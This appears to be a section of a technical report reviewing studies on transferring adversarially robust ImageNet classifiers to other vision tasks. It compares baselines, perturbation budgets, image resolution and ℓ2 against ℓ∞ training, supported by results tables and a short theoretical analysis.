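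The weak baseline also affects a separate finding about width. Salman and colleagues reported that transfer accuracy levels off or falls as standard networks get wider, as Hossein Azizpour and colleagues had found earlier, whereas robust networks keep improving. In their fixed-feature results, however, doubling the width of ResNet-50 helps both kinds of model about equally: averaged over the 12 datasets, the standard model gains 0.8 points and the robust model with a budget of 3 gains 1.0. The results differ only at the next doubling, where the robust model gains another 1.2 points and the standard model loses 1.2. The evidence that width hurts standard networks therefore comes mainly from the one model that looks faulty. There is stronger evidence that width helps robust networks, since they improve at both doublings.

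### Low baselines on CIFAR

Another problem with the large CIFAR gains is that the standard models score lower than similar models in other studies. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) reports that a linear classifier trained on the frozen features of PyTorch's standard ResNet-50 reached 91.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.90% on CIFAR-100. The standard ResNet-50 in Salman and colleagues' experiments reached only 79.61% and 57.94%.

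Salman and colleagues' best robust ResNet-50 scored 94.77% on CIFAR-10 and 79.43% on CIFAR-100. Its advantage would be 3.4 and 5.5 points over the baselines from Ericsson and colleagues, instead of 15.2 and 21.5 over Salman and colleagues' own. This comparison is rough, because the robust model might also have scored higher with Ericsson and colleagues' method of fitting the classifier. But this difference in advantage suggests that the large gains depend partly on the transfer procedure. Salman and colleagues trained on random crops of tiny images enlarged to ImageNet size, which may hurt standard features more than robust ones. The adapting batch-normalization statistics could also have contributed.

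Changes to standard training can matter as much as adversarial training. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), a standard ResNet-50 trained for 1,000 epochs with strong augmentation reached 66.7% on Cars with a linear classifier. The best robust model of Salman and colleagues, a network four times as wide, reached 51.35%. The longer training and stronger augmentation significantly improved linear classification on some target datasets, but did not improve ImageNet accuracy. Practitioners who want good frozen features therefore have reason to consider a better-trained standard model as well as a robust one.

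The full-network baselines look sounder. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the same 1,000-epoch model reached 86.4%, not far above the 85.02% of the standard ResNet-50 in the robust-transfer experiments. The best robust ResNet-50 reached 87.26%, one to two points above these two baselines. That gap is probably a better estimate of what robustness adds on CIFAR-100 than the 21-point gain with fixed features.

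### How accuracy and robustness pull against each other

Salman and colleagues explain their results as a trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and robustness. Each should improve transfer when the other is held fixed, but raising the perturbation budget increases robustness and lowers accuracy. Transfer could therefore improve or get worse, depending on which effect is larger. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness research, describes the same trade-off.

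Salman and colleagues tested the effect of accuracy by holding the ℓ2 budget at 3 and varying the architecture across six networks outside the ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 family. They transferred each to seven datasets by full-network transfer. The table lists the standard model's accuracy first and the robust model's second.

| Network | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
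| DenseNet-161 | 77.37% / 66.12% | 97.84% / 98.67% | 86.22% / 84.35% | 94.55% / 91.85% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.32% / 65.92% | 97.47% / 98.22% | 86.33% / 83.05% | 94.26% / 91.46% |
| VGG-16 | 73.66% / 56.78% | 96.08% / 97.27% | 82.23% / 78.19% | 92.63% / 88.06% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 65.26% / 50.05% | 95.86% / 96.91% | 76.51% / 74.08% | 89.78% / 85.63% |
| ShuffleNet | 64.25% / 42.87% | 95.82% / 96.23% | 75.81% / 69.19% | 88.59% / 80.92% |
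| MNASNet | 60.97% / 41.03% | 95.55% / 95.99% | 74.90% / 70.04% | 82.69% / 64.90% |

Among the robust networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy nearly always transfer better, as Kornblith and colleagues found for standard networks. On CIFAR-10, a linear fit on ImageNet accuracy accounts for 97% of the variation in transfer accuracy for robust networks, compared with 79% for standard networks. The fit is also closer for robust networks on CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256 but looser on the other four datasets, so the closer fit that Salman and colleagues highlight does not hold generally. With only six networks, one bad run can also distort the fit. On Flowers, the robust MNASNet scored 26.98%, while the other five robust networks all scored above 91%.

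The same experiment directly compares robust and standard models on six more architectures. With an ℓ2 budget of 3, the robust model transfers better in all 12 comparisons on the CIFAR datasets. On the other five datasets (Caltech-101, Caltech-256, Cars, Flowers and Pets), the standard model transfers better in 29 of 30. So both the CIFAR advantage and the damage that a large ℓ2 budget does to transfer on sharper photographs extend beyond ResNets.

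The other half of the explanation, that robustness helps at equal accuracy, is harder to test because no two versions of the same network have the same accuracy and very different robustness. The standard ResNet-18 (69.79% on ImageNet) and the robust ResNet-50 with a budget of 1 (70.43%) approximately match in accuracy. With fixed features, the ResNet-50 transfers better to eight of the 12 datasets, leading by 4.8 points on Caltech-101 and 22.6 on CIFAR-100, for example. It does worse on Birdsnap, DTD, Flowers and Pets. This is consistent with a benefit from robustness, but ResNet-50 is also larger and gives the linear classifier 2,048 features, four times as many as ResNet-18.

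### Why the best budget depends on the dataset

With fixed features, ResNet-50 transfers best to both CIFAR datasets at a budget of 3. On the other ten datasets, its best budget ranges from 0.01 to 1, and on seven of them it is 0.1 or less. Using the CIFAR budget on these other datasets can reduce accuracy substantially. Accuracy falls from 82.21% for the standard model to 75.42% on Caltech-256, and from 48.35% to 37.10% on Birdsnap.

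Salman and colleagues hypothesize that datasets differ in granularity, meaning the fineness of the details that separate their classes. If two bird species differ only in a small marking, adversarial training with a large perturbation budget can remove the feature needed to distinguish them. A ship and a frog differ in much larger ways, so a network can ignore fine detail and still tell them apart.

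Image size also affects this. CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and Salman and colleagues enlarged them to 256 by 256 for testing before cropping the edges. Each original pixel becomes a block of about 64 pixels. Ignoring the smoothing between blocks, this multiplies the ℓ2 length of any difference between two images by √64, or 8. A budget of 3 on the enlarged image therefore corresponds to about 0.4 on the original. Enlarging the image would not change the ℓ∞ size of the difference, because the largest change in any pixel value stays the same.

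Salman and colleagues tested the idea by shrinking the images in every dataset to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarging them. The results below are for ResNet-50 with fixed features.

| Dataset | Original images, standard | Original images, ε = 3 | Shrunken images, standard | Shrunken images, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 37.27% | 39.32% | 15.87% | 28.59% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21% | 75.42% | 42.73% | 59.79% |
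| DTD | 68.14% | 59.59% | 41.28% | 43.83% |
| Food | 65.49% | 58.90% | 36.46% | 46.45% |
| Pets | 90.92% | 82.54% | 53.98% | 69.43% |
| SUN397 | 54.69% | 49.30% | 23.62% | 33.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 94.77% | 79.63% | 94.81% |

On Caltech-256, a budget of 3 lowers accuracy by 6.8 points with the original images but raises it by 17.1 points with the shrunken ones. The CIFAR-10 results barely change, as expected, since those images were already 32 by 32. After shrinking, a budget of 3 is best for nine of the 12 datasets, and the other three do best at 1 or 5. Resolution therefore explains most of the difference between CIFAR and the other datasets.

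It is less certain why resolution matters. Shrinking a photograph and enlarging it again spreads each remaining difference over more pixels, as the granularity hypothesis requires, but it also blurs the image. Standard networks may simply perform poorly on blurred images. On Caltech-256, shrinking the images lowers the standard model's accuracy by 39.5 points and the robust model's by 15.6, so much of the robust model's new advantage comes from the standard model's larger drop. Salman and colleagues call resolution a crude proxy for granularity and do not treat the experiment as conclusive.

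Retraining the whole network removes most of this advantage. On the shrunken Caltech-256 images, the standard ResNet-50 then reaches 68.02% and the best robust one 70.66%, a gap of 2.6 points. The standard network can evidently learn to handle blurry images if training can change its early layers.

The resolution of the target images is thus a useful guide for choosing an ℓ2 source model. A budget of 1 to 3 suits small images that need enlarging. For sharp photographs, a budget of 0.1 or less is safer, and a standard model will often do just as well.

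### Object detection and segmentation

Classification assigns one label to a whole image. Object detection labels each object and draws a box around it, and instance segmentation marks each object's exact outline. Detection and segmentation systems usually get their features from an ImageNet classifier, called the backbone. Salman and colleagues trained such systems with standard and robust ResNet-50 backbones on two common benchmarks, PASCAL VOC and the larger COCO, using the default settings of the Detectron2 software.

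The scores are average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the predicted boxes or outlines match the labelled objects. Microsoft's post lists the results for the best robust backbone.

| Task | Standard | Robust | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC detection, boxes | 52.80 | 53.87 | +1.07 |
| COCO detection, boxes | 39.61 | 40.13 | +0.52 |
| COCO segmentation, boxes | 40.74 | 41.04 | +0.30 |
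| COCO segmentation, outlines | 36.98 | 37.23 | +0.25 |

The gains are consistent but small, and the way the models were compared favours the robust ones. On VOC, Salman and colleagues tried twelve robust backbones and only one standard one. On COCO, they used shorter training runs to pick three robust backbones, then trained those three and the standard backbone in full and averaged the results over four runs.

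A stronger standard backbone was also available. Detectron2's settings suit a slightly different version of ResNet-50, and the standard model of that version scored 0.07 AP higher than the best robust one on COCO detection. The robust backbones still beat it on the other measures without further tuning. A robust backbone seems a reasonable option for detection, but switching to a different standard ResNet-50 can make about as much difference.

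### Transfer with few training images

Utrera and colleagues studied how the benefit changes with the amount of target data. They used four ResNet-50 source models: one standard, one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and two trained with ℓ∞ budgets. The six target datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). The images in all six are low-resolution, and the researchers enlarged them.

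They fine-tuned each model on random subsets doubling in size from 100 to 25,600 images, and on the full training set. Small subsets give unstable results, so they averaged over 20 runs for subsets of up to 1,600 images and over fewer runs for larger ones. The full-set results come from a single run. Each cell below gives the standard model's accuracy and then the ℓ2-robust model's, after retraining the last three blocks and the final classifier.

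| Dataset | 100 images | 800 images | 3,200 images | 12,800 images | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.49% / 51.89% | 74.20% / 78.68% | 83.77% / 87.56% | 91.95% / 93.20% | 95.36% / 95.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.97% / 8.54% | 27.57% / 33.68% | 51.46% / 56.91% | 69.92% / 71.61% | 78.49% / 79.24% |
| SVHN | 23.50% / 37.90% | 49.17% / 71.19% | 74.31% / 85.55% | 88.70% / 92.86% | 95.33% / 96.02% |
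| MNIST | 68.69% / 83.83% | 91.81% / 96.05% | 96.40% / 98.13% | 98.52% / 99.11% | 99.19% / 99.42% |
| KMNIST | 34.29% / 51.76% | 63.00% / 79.67% | 81.42% / 89.68% | 94.32% / 96.21% | 98.07% / 98.35% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.11% / 71.80% | 82.73% / 85.21% | 87.97% / 89.43% | 91.56% / 92.09% | 94.51% / 94.72% |

The robust model outperformed the standard one in 59 of 60 comparisons across all subset sizes. The exception was Fashion-MNIST with 25,600 images, where it trailed by 0.18 points. The gains are largest with little data and shrink to less than one point on every full dataset. The biggest was 24.7 points, on SVHN with 400 images. The gain does not always grow as data become scarcer. On CIFAR-100, it peaks at 7.8 points with 1,600 images, because 100 images provide only one per class and both models do badly.

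Robust models can match or beat standard models trained on twice as many labelled images. On CIFAR-10, the robust model trained on 1,600 images (83.76%) matched the standard model trained on 3,200 (83.77%). On SVHN and KMNIST, the robust model trained on 1,600 images beat the standard one trained on 3,200 by more than three points. Robust models also learned faster. With 3,200 training images, they were ahead on all six datasets after both 11 and 21 epochs.

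Pretraining, whether robust or standard, mattered less when training data was plentiful. Utrera and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on each target dataset, updating the whole network. It reached only 19.51% accuracy with 800 SVHN images, but with the full training sets it beat all the transferred models on SVHN, MNIST and KMNIST.

Robust models do not always help when data are scarce. All six datasets have low-resolution images, for which large ℓ2 budgets work well anyway. The study by Salman and colleagues includes small datasets with sharper images, such as Flowers, with 20 training images per class, and Pets, with about 100. On both, the best robust models hardly differ from the best standard ones. Scarce data seem to magnify an advantage that depends first on the kind of image. Testing small subsets of a high-resolution dataset with a range of small budgets would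 answer the question better than either study does.

### How many blocks to retrain

The table above uses three retrained blocks because that setting gave the best results overall. On all six datasets, the ℓ2-robust model did better with one or three blocks than with zero or nine, and the other source models showed the same pattern.

Retraining an intermediate number of blocks makes sense because retraining only the classifier keeps features suited to ImageNet, while retraining more than half the network on a small dataset risks overwriting useful ones. The best number of blocks also varied with the target dataset. Retraining fewer blocks worked better for the CIFAR datasets, whose photographs show objects similar to ImageNet's. The other datasets contain digits, characters and clothing, so the last layers probably need to change more.

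Retraining nine blocks might have worked as well as retraining three if the learning rate had been lower. Utrera and colleagues used a starting learning rate of 0.1 for every model. Salman and colleagues used 0.01 or 0.001 and got good results from retraining the entire network, including 98.15% on CIFAR-10 with a robust ResNet-50. A high learning rate makes large changes to pretrained weights, and this is likely to do more damage when more of the network is retrained.

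### Transformers and specialist images

Both studies used convolutional networks, and none of their datasets contains medical or satellite images. Evidence from outside these conditions is limited and mostly indirect. It concerns models trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. These models keep high accuracy on clean images and differ from the robust models in the 2020 studies.

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, trained a vision transformer on both clean and adversarial images. A vision transformer usually reads its prediction from an extra input called the classification token. They gave the network one token for clean images and another for adversarial ones, and shared nearly all the other weights. This raised clean ImageNet accuracy by 1.12 points, to 83.76%, and the model also did well on altered versions of ImageNet. Adversarial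 images can thus improve a transformer's features for clean images, but these tests covered only ImageNet's own classes, not transfer to new tasks.

*A Data-Efficient Deep Learning Framework for Segmentation and Classification of Histopathology Images* (2022) compared ordinary ImageNet weights with weights from AdvProp, another method that mixes clean and adversarial images, as starting points for networks that analyse images of tissue samples. The best segmentation score was 0.843 with AdvProp and 0.8463 with ordinary weights. AdvProp helped some of the smaller networks, while ordinary weights worked better for the larger ones. The best scores are too close to favour either method, and they show no sign of the large gains seen on CIFAR or SVHN.

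Robust models might do better on specialist images than on web photographs. Ericsson and colleagues found little or no correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer to a dataset of skin lesions, so the ImageNet accuracy that a robust model loses may matter less there. But a diagnosis can depend on fine detail, which training with a large ℓ2 budget teaches a network to ignore. A hospital or mapping agency would need to compare several budgets, including zero, on its own images.

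## ℓ2 against ℓ∞: which source models transfer better

Both 2020 studies also transferred some ℓ∞ models, and in both the ℓ2 models usually did slightly better, typically by about one percentage point. A badly chosen budget can lower accuracy by more than that, and chance differences between individual source models could explain the lead. The lead appears only on small images enlarged to ImageNet size, so it may not hold for ordinary photographs.

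### Four ResNet-50s on small images

The two ℓ∞ source models in the study by Utrera and colleagues had budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The table compares them with the standard and ℓ2 models after the last three blocks and the classifier were retrained on 800 images, 3,200 images or the full training set. Bold marks the best model in each row.

| Dataset | Images | Standard | ℓ2, 3 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
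|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 800 | 74.20% | 78.68% | **78.99%** | 75.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,200 | 83.77% | **87.56%** | 87.34% | 85.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | all | 95.36% | **95.86%** | 95.60% | 94.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 800 | 27.57% | **33.68%** | 32.55% | 30.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,200 | 51.46% | **56.91%** | 55.79% | 51.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | all | 78.49% | 79.24% | **79.51%** | 76.06% |
| SVHN | 800 | 49.17% | **71.19%** | 68.84% | 70.19% |
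| SVHN | 3,200 | 74.31% | **85.55%** | 81.57% | 84.40% |
| SVHN | all | 95.33% | **96.02%** | 95.42% | 95.63% |
| KMNIST | 800 | 63.00% | 79.67% | 77.73% | **80.68%** |
| KMNIST | 3,200 | 81.42% | **89.68%** | 88.26% | 89.14% |
| KMNIST | all | 98.07% | 98.35% | 98.19% | **98.38%** |

An ℓ∞ model beats the ℓ2 model in four of these twelve rows, never by more than about a point. Across all six datasets and ten training-set sizes in the study, the ℓ2 model beats the 4/255 model in 56 of 60 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average. It beats the 8/255 model in 53 of 60, by 1.3 points on average. Against whichever ℓ∞ model does better in each comparison, it wins 49 of 60, with an average lead of 0.4 points.

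Much of the lead over the 4/255 model comes from SVHN, where it averages 2.4 points and reaches 4.1 with 200 training images. On the other five datasets, it averages 0.6 points. With the full training sets, the two models are within 0.6 points of each other on all six datasets.

The budget often matters more than the norm. On CIFAR-100, the ℓ∞ model trained at 4/255 beats the one trained at 8/255 by an average of 2.9 points, about six times the ℓ2 model's lead over the 4/255 model. On SVHN and KMNIST, the 8/255 model does better than the 4/255 model by a little over one point. Utrera and colleagues suggest that a large perturbation destroys low-level features that ImageNet and the CIFAR datasets share, and that these features matter less for recognizing digits and characters. They had only one ℓ2 model, so they could not check whether an ℓ2 budget of 1 or 5 would have shown the same pattern.

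### How far to trust the lead

Utrera and colleagues fine-tuned all their models from four source models. Their error bars cover the random choice of target images and the randomness of fine-tuning, but not the variation from retraining the source models with new random seeds. Their comparison of the norms therefore has a sample of one ℓ2 model and two ℓ∞ models.

Results from Salman and colleagues give a rough idea of how much source models vary. Their ResNet-50s trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 are nearly the same model, yet with fixed features on DTD they scored 68.14%, 70.21%, 67.52%, 68.16% and 68.21%, respectively. Some of that variation probably comes from fitting the classifier, but a one-point difference between norms is hard to interpret when two almost standard models differ by 2.7 points.

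Models with the same nominal budget can also differ a lot. The ℓ2 model that Utrera and colleagues downloaded has an ImageNet accuracy of 57.90%, while the one Salman and colleagues trained at the same budget reaches 62.83%. For the ℓ∞ models at 8/255, the accuracies are 47.91% and 54.53%. These differences carry over to transfer. On the full CIFAR-100 training set, the downloaded 8/255 model did 2.4 points worse than the standard model, but Salman and colleagues' 8/255 model did 1.5 points better with full-network transfer. The two groups also fine-tuned differently, so the source models may not fully explain the gap in transfer.

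Clean accuracy was not equal across the downloaded models either. The ℓ2 model's 57.90% lies between the 62.42% of the 4/255 ℓ∞ model and the 47.91% of the 8/255 one. By linear interpolation, an ℓ∞ model trained at about 5.2/255 would match the ℓ2 model's clean accuracy. Interpolating the transfer results in the same way gives the ℓ2 model an average lead of 1.0 points over that hypothetical ℓ∞ model, so unequal clean accuracy probably does not explain the lead. If transfer accuracy peaks between the two budgets instead of changing linearly, the true lead is smaller.

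### Why small images may favour ℓ2

A more serious limitation is that both studies used small target images and enlarged them, which increases the ℓ2 distance between classes but not the ℓ∞ distance.

Suppose two classes of 32-by-32 images differ by a faint pattern that changes every pixel value by 0.02. To erase the pattern, an attack has to move each value halfway, by 0.01. After the images are enlarged to 224 by 224, this change has an ℓ2 norm of about 3.9, which exceeds a budget of 3, but an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.01, well within a budget of 4/255 (about 0.016). ℓ∞ training would therefore teach a network to ignore this pattern, but ℓ2 training would not.

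Now suppose two bird species differ in a small marking that covers a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in a sharp photograph, and every value in the patch differs by 0.1. Changing each of the 3,072 values by 0.05 is enough to erase the difference. This change has an ℓ2 length of 2.8, which is within the budget of 3, but its ℓ∞ size is 0.05, about three times the limit of 4/255. This time ℓ2 training would remove the useful feature and ℓ∞ training would keep it.

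Real networks are not this simple, but the examples suggest that the ranking on enlarged CIFAR images could reverse on detailed photographs. The choice of norm could also matter more there. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3, retraining little more than the last layer. The robust model led by 26.4 points on SVHN (76.90% against 50.46%) but trailed by 17.7 on a dataset of bird species (35.91% against 53.58%). It also trailed on cars, dogs, flowers and indoor scenes. If an ℓ∞ model with the same ImageNet accuracy closed a quarter of the gap on birds, the effect would be larger than almost any difference between the norms on small images. Terzi and colleagues did not test this, because their robust models were all trained with ℓ2.

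### The same recipe under both norms

Salman and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they trained their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ models with the same recipe. But they report ℓ∞ transfer results only in an appendix, and only for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

An ℓ2 budget of 3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 give these networks almost the same ImageNet accuracy. Salman and colleagues report the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results in separate tables, each with its own standard model as a baseline. The last two columns below are this report's calculations from those tables. "Lead" is the ℓ2 model's accuracy minus the ℓ∞ model's, and "difference in gains" is the same comparison after subtracting each model's baseline.

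| Transfer | Network and target | ℓ2 table: standard | ℓ2 table: 3 | ℓ∞ table: standard | ℓ∞ table: 4/255 | Lead | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 94.77% | 78.16% | 93.35% | +1.42 | −0.03 |
| Fixed features | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 57.94% | 79.43% | 55.57% | 77.17% | +2.26 | −0.11 |
| Fixed features | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 75.91% | 91.59% | 75.02% | 90.56% | +1.03 | +0.14 |
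| Fixed features | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 54.58% | 73.91% | 53.86% | 72.19% | +1.72 | +1.00 |
| Full network | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 97.20% | 98.15% | 97.14% | 97.92% | +0.23 | +0.17 |
| Full network | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 85.02% | 87.26% | 84.75% | 86.90% | +0.36 | +0.09 |
| Full network | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 96.41% | 97.09% | 96.05% | 97.04% | +0.05 | −0.31 |
| Full network | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 82.13% | 83.65% | 81.70% | 83.55% | +0.10 | −0.33 |

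Most of ℓ2's lead over ℓ∞ disappears when each robust model is compared with the standard model in its own table. The ℓ2 models score higher in all eight comparisons, by one to two points with fixed features and by less than half a point with full-network transfer. But the standard models in the ℓ2 table also score higher all eight times, and the norm cannot explain that because standard training has no perturbation. With ResNet-50 and fixed features, the gains over the standard model are 15.16 points for ℓ2 and 15.19 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, and 21.49 and 21.60 on CIFAR-100.

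This adjustment assumes that whatever lowered the standard results in the ℓ∞ table also lowered the robust results by the same number of points. That would make sense if, for example, the two sets of transfer runs used different settings. The baselines differ in the same direction every time, so chance alone seems unlikely to explain the difference.

However, a model at 93% has less room to improve than one at 78%, so assuming equal shifts in points may favor ℓ∞ too much. The log-odds scale that Kornblith and colleagues used accounts for this. If the baselines and the robust models shifted equally in log odds, ℓ2 would keep a fixed-feature lead of 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, and of 0.6 and 1.1 points with ResNet-18. The full-network results would stay within 0.3 points of a tie. Together, these estimates suggest that ℓ2 training at this budget adds between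 zero and two points over ℓ∞ with fixed features, and almost nothing when the whole network is retrained.

The comparison changes again at smaller budgets. The next table pairs the ℓ∞ budgets with ℓ2 budgets of equal ImageNet accuracy, for ResNet-50 with fixed features. The ℓ2 figures are interpolated between the budgets at which Salman and colleagues trained models.

| ℓ∞ budget | Matching ℓ2 budget | CIFAR-10: ℓ2 | CIFAR-10: ℓ∞ | CIFAR-100: ℓ2 | CIFAR-100: ℓ∞ |
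|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 0.35 | 90.1% | 90.55% | 72.5% | 72.89% |
| 1/255 | 0.70 | 91.8% | 91.51% | 75.4% | 74.16% |
| 2/255 | 1.4 | 93.2% | 92.74% | 77.5% | 76.22% |
| 4/255 | 2.7 | 94.5% | 93.35% | 79.1% | 77.17% |

ℓ∞ is slightly ahead at the smallest budget, but ℓ2 then takes a lead that grows with the budget. Subtracting the baseline differences of 1.45 and 2.37 points would put ℓ∞ ahead in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.8 points, so which norm is ahead depends on how one treats the baselines. The same subtraction applies to every row, so it doesn't affect the trend with budget. If that trend is real, the choice of norm matters little for a mildly robust model, and ℓ2 becomes relatively more attractive as the budget grows, at least for enlarged small images.

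Comparing the norms at their best budgets gives much the same result as matching. ResNet-50's best fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 94.77% under ℓ2 and 93.68% under ℓ∞, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-100, the best results are the 79.43% (ℓ2) and 77.17% (ℓ∞) already shown. Having more ℓ2 budgets to choose from did not bias this comparison, because the best one was the common budget of 3.

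### Does the norm explain the earlier negative result?

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) found lower clean accuracy when they froze a robust ResNet-50 and retrained only its last layer on CIFAR images. They had used free adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 5/255 to produce the source model. Utrera and colleagues respond by citing their own ℓ2 result, implying that the norm made the difference. Salman and colleagues also mention the conflict but do not explain it.

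ℓ∞ models improved transfer in both 2020 studies, so the norm is a poor explanation. Utrera and colleagues' ℓ∞ model, trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255, beat their standard model on both CIFAR datasets at all ten training-set sizes. Salman and colleagues' ℓ∞ models beat the standard model in all 40 combinations of budget, network, dataset and form of transfer.

The frozen-feature results for ResNet-50 suggest a different explanation.

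| Study | Robust source | CIFAR-10: standard | CIFAR-10: robust | CIFAR-100: standard | CIFAR-100: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | ℓ∞, 5/255 | 90.49% | 88.33% | 72.84% | 68.88% |
| Salman and colleagues | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.16% | 93.35% | 55.57% | 77.17% |
| Salman and colleagues | ℓ2, 3 | 79.61% | 94.77% | 57.94% | 79.43% |

On CIFAR-10, with the same norm, the robust model scores 2.2 points below the standard model in one study and 15.2 points above it in the other. The standard models account for 12.3 points of this 17.4-point disagreement, and the robust models for only 5.0. On CIFAR-100, the standard models account for 17.3 points of a 25.6-point disagreement. More than two thirds of the disagreement therefore comes from how well the standard models transfer, which has nothing to do with ℓ2 or ℓ∞. In the experiments of Salman and colleagues, the two norms differ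 by 1.4 and 2.3 points before any adjustment, less than a tenth of the disagreement.

The standard baselines of Shafahi and colleagues also look more typical, within about a point of those Ericsson and colleagues reported. Terzi and colleagues got 84.72% on CIFAR-10, which is in between. Against a baseline of 90%, the ℓ∞ model's 93.35% would still be a small gain.

The free-trained network's lower ImageNet accuracy may explain its poorer transfer. Its accuracy was 59.05%, about 5 points below that of the 4/255 network of Salman and colleagues, and less accurate robust models tend to transfer worse. Its slightly larger perturbation budget may also have contributed, since the 8/255 model of Utrera and colleagues scored 0.8 and 2.4 points below their standard model on the full CIFAR datasets. How much each factor contributed is unclear, but together they make it unnecessary to assume that ℓ∞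 features transfer badly.

Transfer between the two CIFAR datasets shows the same pattern. Shafahi and colleagues used ℓ∞ source models with a budget of 8/255, and Terzi and colleagues used ℓ2 ones with a budget of 1. From CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, robust models did worse than standard ones under both norms, by 11.0 points with ℓ∞ and 5.7 with ℓ2, so an ℓ2 limit does not guarantee a gain. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the ℓ∞ model did 8.1 points worse than its standard baseline and the ℓ2 model did 9.2 points better. The baselines again account for most of the contrast, since the standard models' accuracies were 13.9 points apart (49.66% and 35.76%) and the robust models' only 3.3 (41.59% and 44.92%). The two groups also used different networks.

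### Comparisons since 2020

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, trained new ResNet-18 source models under both norms using Salman and colleagues' recipe, then retrained only the last layer on CIFAR-10. For source data, they used all of ImageNet, a labelled tenth of it, or that tenth plus the remaining images with labels predicted by another network. Adversarial training helped in all three cases, and they describe the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ curves as showing "similar behavior". They plot the norm comparison without listing the accuracies, so the results can rule out a large difference between the norms but not one of one or two percentage points.

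Their theory gives more detail on when each norm should help. It assumes T source tasks with two classes each. In task t, the classes have mean images $\mu_t$ and $-\mu_t$, and all the $\mu_t$ lie in a shared r-dimensional subspace, where r is much smaller than the number of pixel values p. A learner fits one direction $\beta_t$ per task and combines these directions to estimate the subspace. The target task then needs only a small classifier within the estimated subspace, so a better estimate improves transfer.

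Write $\hat\mu_t$ for the estimate of $\mu_t$ from the training images. Since the attack penalizes $\|\beta_t\|_2$ under ℓ2 and $\|\beta_t\|_1$ under ℓ∞, adversarial training gives

$$\text{ℓ2:}\quad \beta_t=\begin{cases}\hat\mu_t/\|\hat\mu_t\|_2 & \text{if } \|\hat\mu_t\|_2\ge\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \text{ℓ∞:}\quad \beta_{t,j}\propto \mathrm{sign}(\hat\mu_{t,j})\max(|\hat\mu_{t,j}|-\epsilon,\,0).$$

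ℓ2 training discards whole tasks whose signal is weaker than the budget and leaves the others untouched. ℓ∞ training works on single pixel values, shrinking each one by ε and discarding those that reach zero. For example, take an estimate of (4, 3, 0.5) and a budget of 1. The ℓ2 solution keeps its direction, (0.80, 0.60, 0.10), while the ℓ∞ solution drops the weak third value and becomes (0.83, 0.55, 0).

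Deng and colleagues prove that ℓ2 training helps when some tasks have a stronger signal than others, because it puts more weight on these easier tasks. The perturbation budget has to fall between the signal strengths of the weak and strong tasks. ℓ∞ training helps when only a few pixel values carry useful signal. With n images per task, the main term in the bound on the subspace error then falls, up to a logarithmic factor, from $r\sqrt{p/(nT)}$ to $r\sqrt{s^2/(nT)}$, where s is roughly the number of useful values. Without either kind of structure, neither norm can improve much on standard training, which is already close to optimal.

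Photographs probably do not meet the ℓ∞ condition. For an ImageNet-sized image with p = 150,528 pixel values, s would have to be well below √p, which is about 388. Deng and colleagues argue that images are sparse after a suitable transformation, and many image encodings are sparse. But the attack limits changes to pixel values, and rotating the coordinates can change the ℓ∞ norm, though not the ℓ2 norm. Sparsity in another encoding would therefore favour an ℓ∞ limit in that encoding, not in pixels. The theorems also compare each norm with standard training under separate assumptions, so they do not rank ℓ2 against ℓ∞.

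Among other ideas for future work, Utrera and colleagues propose limiting perturbations by frequency instead of by pixel. Under ℓ2 this would change nothing by itself, because a suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves Euclidean length. It would matter only if the limit treated some frequencies differently from others, or used another norm.

A related comparison favoured ℓ∞. *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (2021) trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the same classes with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Average accuracy was 57.75% for standard training, 71.00% for ℓ2 and 73.78% for ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ model was more accurate than the ℓ2 model on 11 of the 15 corruptions, with its largest leads on noise, but was 10 points less accurate on fog. The comparison doesn't test transfer, because the task stays the same. The ℓ∞ model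 also had lower clean accuracy (93.48% against 94.93%), which suggests that its perturbation budget was effectively larger. Still, the results suggest that a norm's advantage on one kind of image may not carry over to another.

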